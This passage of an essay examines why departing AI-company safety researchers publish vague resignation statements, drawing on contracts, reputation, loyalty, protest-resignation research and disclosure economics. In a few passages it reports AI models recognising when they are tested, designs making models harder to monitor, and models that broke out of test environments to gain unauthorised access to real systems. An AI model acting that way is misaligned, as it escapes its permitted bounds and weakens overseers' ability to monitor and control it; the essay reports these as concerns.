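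Korbak and colleagues gave an example when they denied being the source for an article in The Information about supposed new AI designs that would make models harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own work on persuading companies to limit such designs. They didn't explain how, but publicity about a promising technique can make competitors want to copy it.

Leike listed security and confidentiality among the areas where OpenAI should do more. Wanting a company to protect its models and research is consistent with wanting it to be open about its safety failures. One commenter under the *Canaries* post supported contracts that stop people from spreading insights into AI capabilities but opposed contracts that stop them from criticising AI companies.

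A researcher may leave the same information out of a statement because of a duty or by choice. If the company waived the duty, someone who had kept quiet only because of the contract would publish, but someone worried about attackers still would not. Sharma wrote that he would like to share his two documents, so he presumably didn't think they were too dangerous for the public to read, and his footnote is evidence of a duty.

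Confidentiality agreements cover much more than researchers need to withhold to avoid helping rivals or attackers. That risk is a good reason to omit the steps for getting past a safeguard, but rarely a reason to omit when a company skipped a test or who approved the decision. Researchers can also say that they are withholding something dangerous without revealing what it is. A hypothetical statement such as "I found a serious weakness in March, reported it, and won't describe it here" would give a regulator enough to start investigating while helping an attacker very little.

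Barnes mentioned a proposal, which she credited to former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, for getting some of this information out while people are still employed. Companies would mark certain public promises as "underlined statements", and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. Barnes thought this would suit a promise to pause development at a certain capability level until particular safeguards were in place. An employee could then warn the public that the company wasn't keeping the promise, without resigning or publishing an internal document.

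## Caution about reputation and future work

A former employee might leave out details because they want another job in the field or need AI companies to cooperate with their research. This reputational caution would remain even if the company released them from every promise, including confidentiality. It is a concern for their own standing, so it doesn't include keeping quiet about a dangerous technique for fear of what an attacker could do with it.

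### Three motives

Some departing researchers want to stay employable, and only a few companies train frontier models. A hiring manager at one of them may worry that someone who publicly described a former employer's meetings would do it again. This probably makes researchers careful about naming managers or recounting internal arguments. They have less reason to be careful when warning about the whole industry, because no single employer has to answer those warnings.

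Other departing researchers want companies to trust them with confidential information, as anyone who tests unreleased models needs companies to do. This gives them a reason to omit internal facts, even ones that a contract or whistleblower law would let them reveal, but less reason to soften their opinions.

Departing researchers may also want to look like neutral experts, so that both a company and its critics will accept their findings. This gives them good reason to avoid angry language, but a calm, detailed account of a skipped safety test would probably hurt their reputation less than a line about "shiny products". The wish to look neutral therefore explains their mild wording much better than it explains the missing detail.

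Fear for their careers is a weak explanation for why Sharma and Coxon were vague. Sharma planned to write and perhaps study poetry, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Neither described a particular incident, even though they didn't seem to need another job at an AI company. They may still have wanted to keep their options open in case their plans changed.

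This explanation fits Campbell better. She wanted to keep working on AI policy from outside OpenAI, and she wrote one of the mildest statements. But Leike also stayed in the field, and he criticized OpenAI bluntly. Anthropic hired him less than two weeks after his thread. A company may not mind hiring someone who has criticized its competitor.

### Companies' informal powers

Barnes's comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is the best first-hand evidence on the other two motives. She wrote that many researchers and AI company employees, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly "beyond small numbers of trusted people". She mainly blamed confidentiality, a general wish to be "researchers / neutral experts rather than an advocacy group", and the power companies have without using the law.

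Barnes wrote that a company might, at mildest, be "a bit less excited to collaborate on research" with a critic. At worst, it might fire the critic's colleagues or collaborators, make their lives harder, or lie to other employees about the critic's conduct. She gave no example of a company doing any of these things, so her comment is better evidence of what researchers fear than of what companies do.

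The mild end probably matters most to people who work outside the companies. Suppose a former employee starts a small group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and she wants to examine a new model before its release. She needs four things from the company:

- access to the unreleased model
- enough time to test it
- engineers who will answer questions when a result looks odd
- permission to publish what she finds.

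The company can be slightly less helpful with any of these and have an innocent excuse, since its engineers really are busy before a launch. If she gets the model ten days before release instead of thirty, her report will be less thorough. She won't know whether the company was punishing her for something she wrote, and a lawyer would find nothing to object to. If she expects this, she may tone down her departure statement even though nobody has threatened her and the company may never have intended to punish her.

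Barnes could sell her OpenAI shares to reduce a conflict of interest, but METR would still depend on AI companies for access to the models it tests. Another commenter on the *Canaries* post accepted that people in safety and policy jobs should usually avoid strong opinions about particular companies, but thought it was "a big deal" if they had personal incentives to keep quiet when they ought to speak, especially undisclosed ones. Depending on a company for access creates such an incentive, although outsiders can see it more easily than a secret contract.

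Companies also need testers the public believes, so a group that never criticised anyone would be of little use to them. In the same 2024 comment, Barnes said AI companies shouldn't have non-disparagement provisions, and two years later OpenAI still asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Moderate public criticism didn't end that relationship, though OpenAI had already disowned the policy Barnes criticised.

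These informal powers explain why researchers leave out names better than they explain why researchers leave out facts. An executive may shrug off a general attack on the company, but may remember being named when the author next asks for access. But, like a non-disparagement clause, these powers give people more reason to say nothing than to do what Leike did, which was to criticise the company without giving figures.

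### How people leave ordinary jobs

Many people in ordinary jobs don't explain why they are leaving. In *Saying Goodbye*, Klotz and Bolino (2016) asked full-time MBA students who had recently left a job how they had resigned, and sorted the answers into seven styles. They then looked for the same styles in supervisors' accounts, surveyed professionals who had recently resigned, and tested how managers react to each style.

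Fradera (2016), in *Bridge Burning and the six other ways to quit your job*, gives the samples as 53 students, 423 people who had resigned from a full-time job in the past year, and nearly 500 adults in the final experiment. Alexander, in *Why do employees leave their jobs?*, lists how often employees and managers reported each style:

| Style | What the person does | Employees' reports | Managers' reports |
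|---|---|---|---|
| By the book | Meets the manager, gives notice and explains why | 31% | 31% |
| Perfunctory | Gives notice but no reason | 29% | 17% |
| Bridge burning | Tries to harm the company or people in it, often with verbal attacks | 10% | 7% |
| Grateful goodbye | Thanks the employer and often offers to help with the handover | 9% | 11% |
| Avoidant | Lets others know instead of telling the manager directly | 9% | 17% |
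| In the loop | Tells the manager in advance about thoughts of leaving | 8% | 8% |
| Impulsive | Walks out without notice | 4% | 9% |

So almost three in ten employees reported leaving in a style that includes no reason. Others may have given a reason that wasn't the real one. In an article summarised by Advisory Board (2019), Klotz and Bolino wrote that research suggests "a large percentage of employees are not candid" even in exit interviews.

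In SHRM's *7 Ways People Quit Their Jobs*, Bolino said he suspected that people who give no reason for quitting have decided openness would be unwise. This sounds like reputational caution, but it was his guess, not a finding of the studies. The experiment suggests that silence can also harm a reputation. Managers reacted to perfunctory resignations about as badly as to openly hostile ones, apparently because they disliked getting no explanation. In an Oregon State University news release, Klotz advised people who want to leave on good terms to avoid the perfunctory style. Someone who cares about references therefore has reason to explain their decision to the boss in private.

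Klotz and Bolino studied what people told their managers, whereas a departure statement is addressed to the public. AI researchers who are vague in public may have already explained their reasons internally. Sharma, for example, had discussed his concerns in two internal documents. The study also doesn't measure how often people hint at a problem, because perfunctory leavers give no reason at all. It does show that people with no AI secrets or valuable shares to protect often leave without explaining themselves, so a missing reason is weak evidence that a contract is preventing someone from speaking.

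Klotz and Bolino also found that people who burned bridges or quit on impulse reported more abuse from their supervisors and less fair treatment. If the same is true at AI companies, an angry farewell may partly reflect how the company treated the person leaving, even when that person writes only about safety. However, none of the people discussed here has described abuse by a manager.

### Officials who resign in protest

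Government resignations are a closer comparison, because officials also decide what to tell the public. In their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck surveyed officials who resigned from the US executive branch during the twentieth century and compared them with British ministers. They counted a resignation as a protest if the person's public criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". The criticism could come from six months before the resignation to two years after.

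Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their main results:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

American protesters were also less likely than those who left quietly to return to government in any job (11.8 percent compared with 35.8 percent). The American percentages imply at least 34 protesters. If there were exactly 34, one regained a comparable post and four returned at all. At the quiet resigners' rate, about seven of the 34 would have regained a comparable post.

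In *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, Davis (2017) quoted Weisband and Franck's conclusion that protest was likely to bring "ostracism, rather than respectability." Davis, a law professor, added that the acceptable way to leave Washington was with a bland excuse, such as poor health or a wish to spend time with family.

Shapiro doubted that the figures could support such a conclusion. A new administration may have ended some protesters' chance to return, and others may have been too disillusioned to want another post. The figures also don't show why the quiet resigners were quiet. Shapiro's best example is Thomas Jefferson, who left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 and would count as a quiet resigner. Jefferson had been encouraging James Madison to attack the administration's policy in print, and he went on to lead the first opposition party. A researcher who publishes a mild farewell may likewise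 be more active in private.

The difference between Britain and the United States is more useful here than the American figures alone. Weisband and Franck argued that British ministers could risk protesting because they kept their seats in Parliament, and so still had a job and a platform. A researcher who can move to a competitor, a university or a charity is in a similar position. Someone whose next job requires access to several companies' models is more like an American official who hopes to return to government.

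Public protest doesn't guarantee detail, however. Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938 and firmly condemned the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. But Shapiro notes that Eden kept silent about the incident that led him to resign, Chamberlain's rejection of a secret diplomatic approach from President Roosevelt. Shapiro thought British tradition trained officials to restrain themselves on the most sensitive matters. Eden's silence resembles that of someone who wants to be trusted with secrets. Leike's thread would also count as a protest under Weisband and Franck's definition, so their percentages measure how many people criticise openly, not how many give specifics.

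American officials may have become more willing to protest since then. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark 2021) counted more than a hundred principled resignations during Donald Trump's first term. Many of these officials explained their decisions in letters or newspaper articles, often objecting on moral grounds to policies and rhetoric they found repugnant. The watchdog group CREW counted 72 more in the months after Trump's second term began, in *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*. These counts can't replace the 8.7 percent because neither is given as a share of all resignations.

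Some of the officials in CREW's count had a particular order to object to. Danielle Sassoon, the interim US attorney for the Southern District of New York, resigned after Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, directed her to drop corruption charges against New York City's mayor, Eric Adams. An AI researcher who thinks a company puts too little effort into safety may never receive an order like that.

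### Hubinger and Marks

Current employees are the most exposed to a company's informal powers, so caution about reputation should restrain them more than it restrains people who have left. But Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported much of Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem. This was awkward to publish while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

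Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and posted a longer account of his own. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise get ahead. He said that current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them, and that the plan, as far as one exists, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their own successors. He said he stays because he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely.

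One reply is that their seniority protected them. Anthropic would have attracted enormous attention by firing the head of alignment science for saying that alignment was unsolved. This is plausible, but if Marks is right that senior people are also more worried, they may speak because they are more alarmed, not because they are safer. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, and they can't all have been senior. But signing a petition with many others is much less risky than posting alone, and this one didn't attack any one employer.

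The other reply, that Anthropic already accepted such views, is stronger. Huamani (2026) reported that AI companies have themselves drawn attention to the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the resignation by saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) concluded that Coxon and the company had never disagreed about the facts. Amodei seems to have responded after Hubinger and Marks posted, so they couldn't have relied on his statement, but they would have known his general views.

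This reply also fits what Marks and Hubinger left out. Marks did not repeat Coxon's most damaging charge, that "neither company is acting responsibly", and Hubinger gave Anthropic credit for trying. Marks also said he was writing in a personal capacity. Neither man named an Anthropic decision he thought was wrong. Both were frank about the danger of AI, on which their employer largely agreed with them, but much more careful about the company's own conduct.

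Hubinger and Marks show that reputational caution doesn't stop everyone from making alarming statements, even at work, but their example doesn't establish that an employee could safely publish a dated account of a bad decision. They wrote roughly a month before OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and the firings may have made staff elsewhere more cautious.

### Ridicule

People who speak out also risk looking foolish. Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI doomlord" and was amazed at the huge reaction to what it considered "not-at-all breaking news". It noted that he had acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which exposed him to ridicule from far more people. Other critics accused him of doing more harm than good, a view that a commentary in Fortune rejected as too absolute.

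Some of this ridicule was about the lack of detail. PC Gamer, for example, called Sharma's letter an "epic vaguepost". Someone who cared only about their reputation with the general public would therefore have a reason to be more specific. But future employers and research partners may forgive a vague warning that was ridiculed online much more readily than a detailed account of a private meeting.

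The Fortune commentary suggested that vagueness might even help other researchers speak. Because Coxon gave few details, researchers who speak after him may feel less pressure to prove what they say. Hubinger and Marks had already responded by then without offering proof of misconduct, and few people seem to have demanded it.

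## Ties with colleagues, and whom the letter was written for

Departing researchers usually have friends who still work at the company. They might leave out a name or a meeting to protect those friends, even if they aren't worried about their own careers. Most departure statements praise colleagues, which gives some clues about the author's loyalties.

### Four reasons to praise colleagues

A departing researcher may praise colleagues out of affection, to shield them from blame, to keep some influence over them, or because people usually say something nice when they resign. Each reason leads to a different prediction about the rest of the statement:

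| Reason for the praise | What the rest of the statement should contain |
|---|---|
| Affection | Personal memories; criticism of other people can still be harsh and specific |
| Shielding colleagues from blame | Blame for leaders, competitors or "pressures", but no account of who took part in a bad decision |
| Keeping influence | A request to the people who stay, and nothing that would insult them |
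| Convention | Stock phrases, with thanks for bosses as well as colleagues |

Only the wish to shield colleagues gives the author a direct reason to be vague. The author may be protecting them from the public, or from the company, if Barnes was right that a company might punish a critic's colleagues. An author who wants to keep influence with colleagues may soften the tone, because people rarely take advice from someone who has just insulted them. But colleagues are more likely to act on a clear request than on a hint.

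### Leike's appeal to OpenAI's staff

In the thread that Mowshowitz reproduced, Leike wrote "I love my team" and praised people elsewhere in OpenAI, then criticised the leadership's priorities. He ended by telling "all OpenAI employees" that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, and added, "I am counting on you."

This fits loyalty to his peers better than a general wish to avoid offence. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid offence would also have been kind to OpenAI's leaders, who had the most power to hurt him. Barret Zoph was kind to them when he left the company's post-training team in September 2024. Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* quotes him thanking "OpenAI leadership such as Sam and Greg" and describing his manager as excellent. John Schulman, a co-founder, went further when he left for Anthropic in August 2024, three months after Leike had complained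 about the leaders' priorities. Schulman told colleagues that he wasn't leaving over a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it.

Leike may have thanked people out of convention, but his closing appeal suggests that he still hoped to influence the staff. He may also have wanted to make clear that he didn't blame them for the company's priorities.

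However, loyalty to his peers explains little of what is missing from the thread. It gave him no reason to leave out how much computing power his team had asked for. Those figures would have embarrassed the leadership and might have helped the colleagues who still needed the computing power.

### Sharma's praise

Sharma thanked his colleagues at Anthropic for, among other things, "a willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". PC Gamer dismissed this part of the letter as "LinkedIn-brained stuff". That is partly fair, since most technology companies could claim "intellectual brilliance and determination". But Sharma also recalled reading a Mary Oliver poem to three colleagues at a team retreat in August 2024. People don't include memories like that out of convention, so at least some of the praise probably came from affection.

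The praise also protects Sharma's colleagues from blame. Readers who are told that the people at Anthropic stand for what is good will tend to look elsewhere for the source of the "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma also shared the blame by writing that he had seen the same difficulty in himself.

There is less evidence that he wanted to keep his influence. He didn't ask his colleagues to do anything, and he ended with good wishes and another poem. He had already tried to change the company from the inside, and may have felt that he had said what he could.

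### Protecting people without hiding events

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described many of his former colleagues as "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". He wrote that safety researchers want to do right but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. In his account, less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He named his former manager, Evan Hubinger, only to vouch that Hubinger meant what he had said about extinction.

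Blaming competition shields individuals. Benton insisted that his warning was "not about one particular company", and he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. He described no close call, so a reader can't tell whether he knew of one or was making a general judgement about Anthropic's defences.

Coxon was also gentler about the people he had just left. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". This makes Anthropic's staff sound more thoughtful but not obviously less responsible, because they know more about the danger they are helping to create.

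An author can protect people and still describe events. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recounted scenes from his time there in 2022 and 2023, but swapped some pronouns and other identifying details. In one scene, an unnamed co-founder tells him in a casual chat that "serious people" in Washington are watching AI closely and trust the co-founder. Vendrov warned that he was working from memory and giving only the gist of conversations, but his account still describes far more events than Ngo's or Sharma's farewell. He hoped that his former colleagues would "fill in the rest of the picture".

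Concern for colleagues therefore explains why these statements leave out names, but it poorly explains why they leave out events. It explains missing events better at a small company or on a small team, where describing an event might be enough to identify the people involved.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) studied what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and speaking up to fix the problem "voice". Loyalty makes people more willing to stay and use voice. In one of his examples, Nigeria's railways declined and the customers who cared most about quality switched to road transport, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest.

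A public farewell is usually both exit and voice, in Hirschman's terms. He thought the hippies' withdrawal from conventional American society was "so spectacular" that it was closer to voice than the quiet departures of earlier settlers were.

AI researchers combine voice and exit in very different proportions. Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders for some time, left, and then criticised them publicly. Sharma wrote internal documents, left, and announced a period of silence, so most of his voice came before his exit. Hubinger and Marks used voice without leaving. Mehta and Neyshabur, who wanted to start something new, seem to have simply left.

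Hirschman's railway example also suggests a problem with Leike's appeal, because he was asking employees to change the company's culture while the people most likely to push for that change were leaving.

Hirschman's scheme fits these departures badly in some ways. He wrote about loyalty to an organisation, but Leike was loyal to OpenAI's staff and its mission while opposing its leaders. Exit also normally gets people away from the problem. A railway customer who switches to trucks no longer suffers from late trains, and Hirschman thought Americans who moved away from a community soon stopped caring what happened to it. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone is in as much danger after resigning as before, so they have a reason to keep talking about the company.

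Hirschman also assumed at first that people generally lost nothing by exit unless loyalty made it painful, and that voice took time and effort. But OpenAI's researchers in early 2024 could lose a fortune by leaving and refusing to sign the release. Hirschman revised his view of voice in a later essay, because the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 had reminded him that people sometimes find speaking out rewarding in itself. Sharma, who hoped to devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", may be an example.

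The scheme's biggest limitation for explaining vagueness is that Hirschman asked whether people speak up, not how much detail they give. "I disagree with your priorities" and "you skipped the safety test in March" (invented examples) both count equally as voice.

His account of loyalty still helps explain when people become critical. He argued that immigrants who had sacrificed a lot to reach the United States put off admitting any doubts about it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes something similar at Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and quit in the late summer of 2026. People whose identities are rooted in altruism, Zarkesh wrote, find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh fully appreciated this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving, so a goodbye note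 written in someone's last week comes too early to reflect that kind of realization. Zarkesh published the essay after three months and hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic.

### What colleagues already knew

A statement that is vague to a stranger can be precise to a colleague. Suppose someone writes "After Tuesday's meeting, I can't stay" (an invented example). People who attended the meeting would know what the writer meant, but a stranger would learn only that there was a meeting.

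Several of the vaguest farewells began as messages to colleagues. Ngo first posted his on Slack, and Transformer quotes his closing wishes for "all of you", meaning the people who were staying. Campbell also posted hers, which began "Hi all", on Slack before publishing it.

Campbell told her colleagues to "act with appropriate gravitas" because they were not building "just another tech product". Six months earlier, Leike had ended his thread by telling OpenAI's employees to act with "the gravitas appropriate for what you're building", after complaining about "shiny products". Campbell may not have intended the echo, but her colleagues were much better placed than outsiders to notice it. A colleague who remembered Leike's thread might have concluded that she was taking his side, while to an outsider her advice looks like a platitude.

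Leike's ending was partly for insiders, even though he posted it publicly. He urged staff to "feel the AGI", a slogan Sutskever had popularised inside the company, and signed off with ":openai-heart:", a code in the format that Slack turns into an emoji but X showed as plain text.

Even colleagues can't always work out what a departing researcher has left vague. OpenAI hired heavily in 2024, so many people who read Ngo's post had probably joined after the board tried to remove Altman. Those who were there at the time would have known which "events" he meant, but not necessarily which questions about them he still wanted answered.

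Sharma's letter to colleagues probably lost more context when it reached the public. Anthropic's staff could presumably read the two internal documents in which he had discussed the "pressures" in greater detail, but the public got only the titles. For his colleagues, the letter was a short goodbye from someone who had already explained his concerns at length.

### When a goodbye reaches millions

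Sharma posted his letter on X before heading to work on his last day. A few days after leaving, he wrote on Substack, as mrinank, that he hadn't expected so many people to share it, or to receive invitations from podcasts and news programmes. "I just wished to say goodbye honestly, lovingly, before entering a period of quiet," he said.

The letter drew more than 7 million views, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that many commentators suspected compromises on safety. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* was less charitable, describing the letter as expressing deep concern for "something".

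But Sharma, Ngo and Campbell each chose to post their letters publicly, so it is hard to argue that they weren't writing for the public.

People can post publicly and still expect a small audience. Most posts reach few people beyond the author's followers, and many of a safety researcher's followers will know the background. An author may also want to show everyone the same text, because a separate public version could look like an attempt to hide something. Sharma made his remark after a week of ridicule, so he had reason to play down his ambitions for the letter, but his surprise is believable.

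But the footnotes suggest that he did have outsiders in mind. He identified three people as "my former colleagues", which Anthropic's staff would have known. He also explained that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing his two documents, which he would have had little reason to tell people who could already read them. He probably wrote or revised these notes for the public version, so he had a chance to explain the "pressures" to outsiders, but he didn't explain them there.

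Campbell adapted her message too. When she published it, she added an introduction explaining that she had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, the service through which other companies use its models. She also listed questions she wanted to work on next, but added nothing about the "shifts" that had unsettled her. At least one reader thanked her for "being transparent with the community about why you left".

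Writing for colleagues explains why these messages started out with little detail, but not why the researchers added so little before publishing them. Sharma chose to wait before saying more even after he knew how widely people had shared his letter.

If the original audience were the main cause of vagueness, statements written for the public from the start should be much more specific:

| Statement | First readers | Most specific point about the company's conduct |
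|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2024 | Colleagues | None |
| Campbell, 2024 | Colleagues | The closure of her team |
| Sharma, 2026 | Colleagues | The titles of two internal documents about "pressures" |
| Leike, 2024 | The public | His team's shortage of computing power |
| Coxon, 2026 | The public | No particular decision |
| Benton, 2026 | The public | Safety incidents that were already public |
| Zarkesh, 2026 | The public, addressed to former colleagues | Two changes of safety policy |

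The public statements are somewhat more specific, but seven cases are too few to conclude much from the difference. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 is further evidence against a large effect, because its signatories wrote it for the public and Platformer still found that it lacked detail.

Zarkesh's essay is the most useful comparison because it has both audiences. Zarkesh thought the whole world deserved to understand the situation, but dedicated the essay to former colleagues and praised them warmly. Zarkesh even described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as driven by "an immense care for the world". But Zarkesh also made specific criticisms, arguing that safety policies had given way to competitive pressure and giving two examples, each with a link to a public article. Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, and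 it had reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store customers' data.

The praise is part of Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic's staff accept compromises because they are altruistic and think the world is safer with Anthropic ahead. Readers at Anthropic may find that easier to consider than an accusation of greed, so the praise could both express affection and help persuade them.

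Like Hitzig, Zarkesh is vague about what only employees could see. Zarkesh mentions "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind, but doesn't describe a proposal that failed to meet it. Former colleagues may remember one, but Zarkesh was also writing for the public, so shared knowledge can't be the whole reason for leaving out an example.

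## Whether a vague statement hides an incident

A contract, a shareholding or a friendship can explain why someone left an incident out of a statement, but only if there was an incident. An incident here is a specific event or decision that matters to the public and that the author knows about but outsiders don't. Readers often assume either that a vague statement must hide an incident or that it can't.

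### Two opposed arguments

People who think a vague statement conceals something reason roughly like this:

1. The author has signalled a serious problem at the company but hasn't identified an incident.
2. Nobody becomes that worried about a company without knowing of an incident.
3. Therefore the author knows of an incident and is concealing it.

People who think there is nothing behind the statement start from the same observation:

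1. The author has signalled a serious problem at the company but hasn't identified an incident.
2. Anyone who knew of an incident, and was willing to criticise the company publicly, would identify it.
3. A worry that doesn't come from an incident is baseless.
4. Therefore the author's worry is baseless.

The argument that a vague statement hides an incident fails because people do become very worried about a company without knowing of one. Ngo wrote that his decision to leave OpenAI had no single main driver, and Coxon's stated reasons for leaving Anthropic didn't include an incident.

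The argument for dismissal has two flaws. People who know of an incident may have good reasons not to identify it, such as a confidentiality duty or a friend who was present, and some don't complain publicly at all. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, gives the example of Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI without complaining publicly, but who had sent an internal message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects.

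A worry can also be well founded without an incident. An engineer who knows that a bridge carries twice the traffic it was designed for has good reason to worry before anything cracks.

### Concerns without an incident

People often lose trust in someone through many small episodes. Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that removed Altman in November 2023. In testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported by Fortune (2026), she said the board had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. A researcher who has lost trust this way may remember dozens of episodes, none of which would convince a stranger on its own. If the researcher published just one, readers could dismiss it as trivial.

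Other people worry about a company's direction. Suppose that safety researchers make up 20 percent of a company's research staff one year, 15 percent the next and 10 percent the year after. Each fall may have an innocent explanation, such as a hiring drive on other teams, and perhaps nobody ever decided to shrink the safety team. Leike's complaint that safety had taken a back seat over "the past years" was mostly about direction.

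A forecast is about something that hasn't happened, so there can't be an incident to name. Hitzig said OpenAI would probably keep its promises about advertising at first, but expected it to break them later. Platformer had some sympathy for insiders who warn about problems before they happen, and compared their work to journalism, but noted that such warnings can look foolish if the problem never arrives.

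The absence of an incident doesn't fully excuse vagueness, because all these worries can be stated precisely. Someone who has lost trust can describe two or three of the episodes that caused it. Someone who dislikes the company's direction can give figures for two different years, and a forecaster can give a date and say what would prove the forecast wrong. On the day of the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper about the path from GPT-4 to superintelligence. Platformer preferred it to the letter, though it considered the paper's hypotheses not yet testable. Aschenbrenner showed that someone can write about AI risk at length and in detail without basing the account on a secret incident.

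### Coxon's reasons for leaving

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement is the best case for testing whether a strong but general accusation hides an incident, because he gave several interviews after posting it.

Coxon's reasons were about the race to build powerful AI. He expected AI systems to become superhuman soon, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wrote that people at Anthropic felt they had to build such systems first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to take. He thought trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better way. He also thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

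The only event mentioned in the thread is the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. Coxon brought it up to explain why he was optimistic about coordination. In his view, such "warning shots" had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". He must have had particular people and conversations in mind but named none. The specifics he withheld were evidence of what people at the companies believe. Fortune (2026) reported that two of his colleagues then publicly confirmed some of it.

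In his interview with Axios, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Axios reported that his breaking point was this pressure combined with models becoming harder to monitor. He said models now know when they are being tested, and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. He also thought Anthropic was sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped people at the company justify pushing ahead.

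Coxon gave a date in other interviews. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. So his blunt criticism was based on a forecast and a direction that worried him.

His remark to Axios is strong evidence against a hidden incident at Anthropic. He had just attacked the company in front of a very large audience, was leaving the industry and had no Anthropic shares to protect, so he had little reason to keep quiet if he had seen safety compromised. But he had worked there for only four months, in pretraining, and could have missed something on another team. The remark also covered only Anthropic. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI, and Axios doesn't report whether he had seen safety compromised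 there.

Several headlines nonetheless suggested that he had witnessed something. Fortune ran *Gambling with our lives*, an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), under a headline about his "alarm at what he saw". The Information titled its newsletter *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in the headline of the article where he said he had seen no such compromise. Gonzales (2026) was closer to his own account in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, writing that he had decided the race was moving too fast for him to stay in it.

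Huamani's article also shows that Coxon didn't need to know about a secret incident to be alarmed. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have worked out precisely when people should treat silence as a sign of something bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic result in 1981, and a used-car market illustrates it well.

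Each seller knows the quality of their car, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Sellers can show buyers a free and reliable inspection report, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth.

- If every seller kept quiet, buyers would offer 50, the average quality. Sellers with cars better than 50 would do better by showing their reports.
- Buyers would then know that the silent sellers had cars worth 50 or less, and would offer them 25. Sellers with cars between 25 and 50 would now show their reports too.
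- The same reasoning repeats at 12.5, 6.25 and so on, until only the seller of the worst possible car has nothing to gain by speaking.

Buyers should therefore assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Economists call this process "unravelling".

If a seller won't describe a car's condition, buyers can infer that the car is bad, because a seller with a good car would describe it. A departing critic wants the public to believe that a company is dangerous, so the same reasoning implies that a vague critic has weak evidence rather than a terrible incident to hide. If researchers could describe incidents freely and readers could check them, anyone with a damning incident would publish it, and readers could conclude that a vague critic didn't have one.

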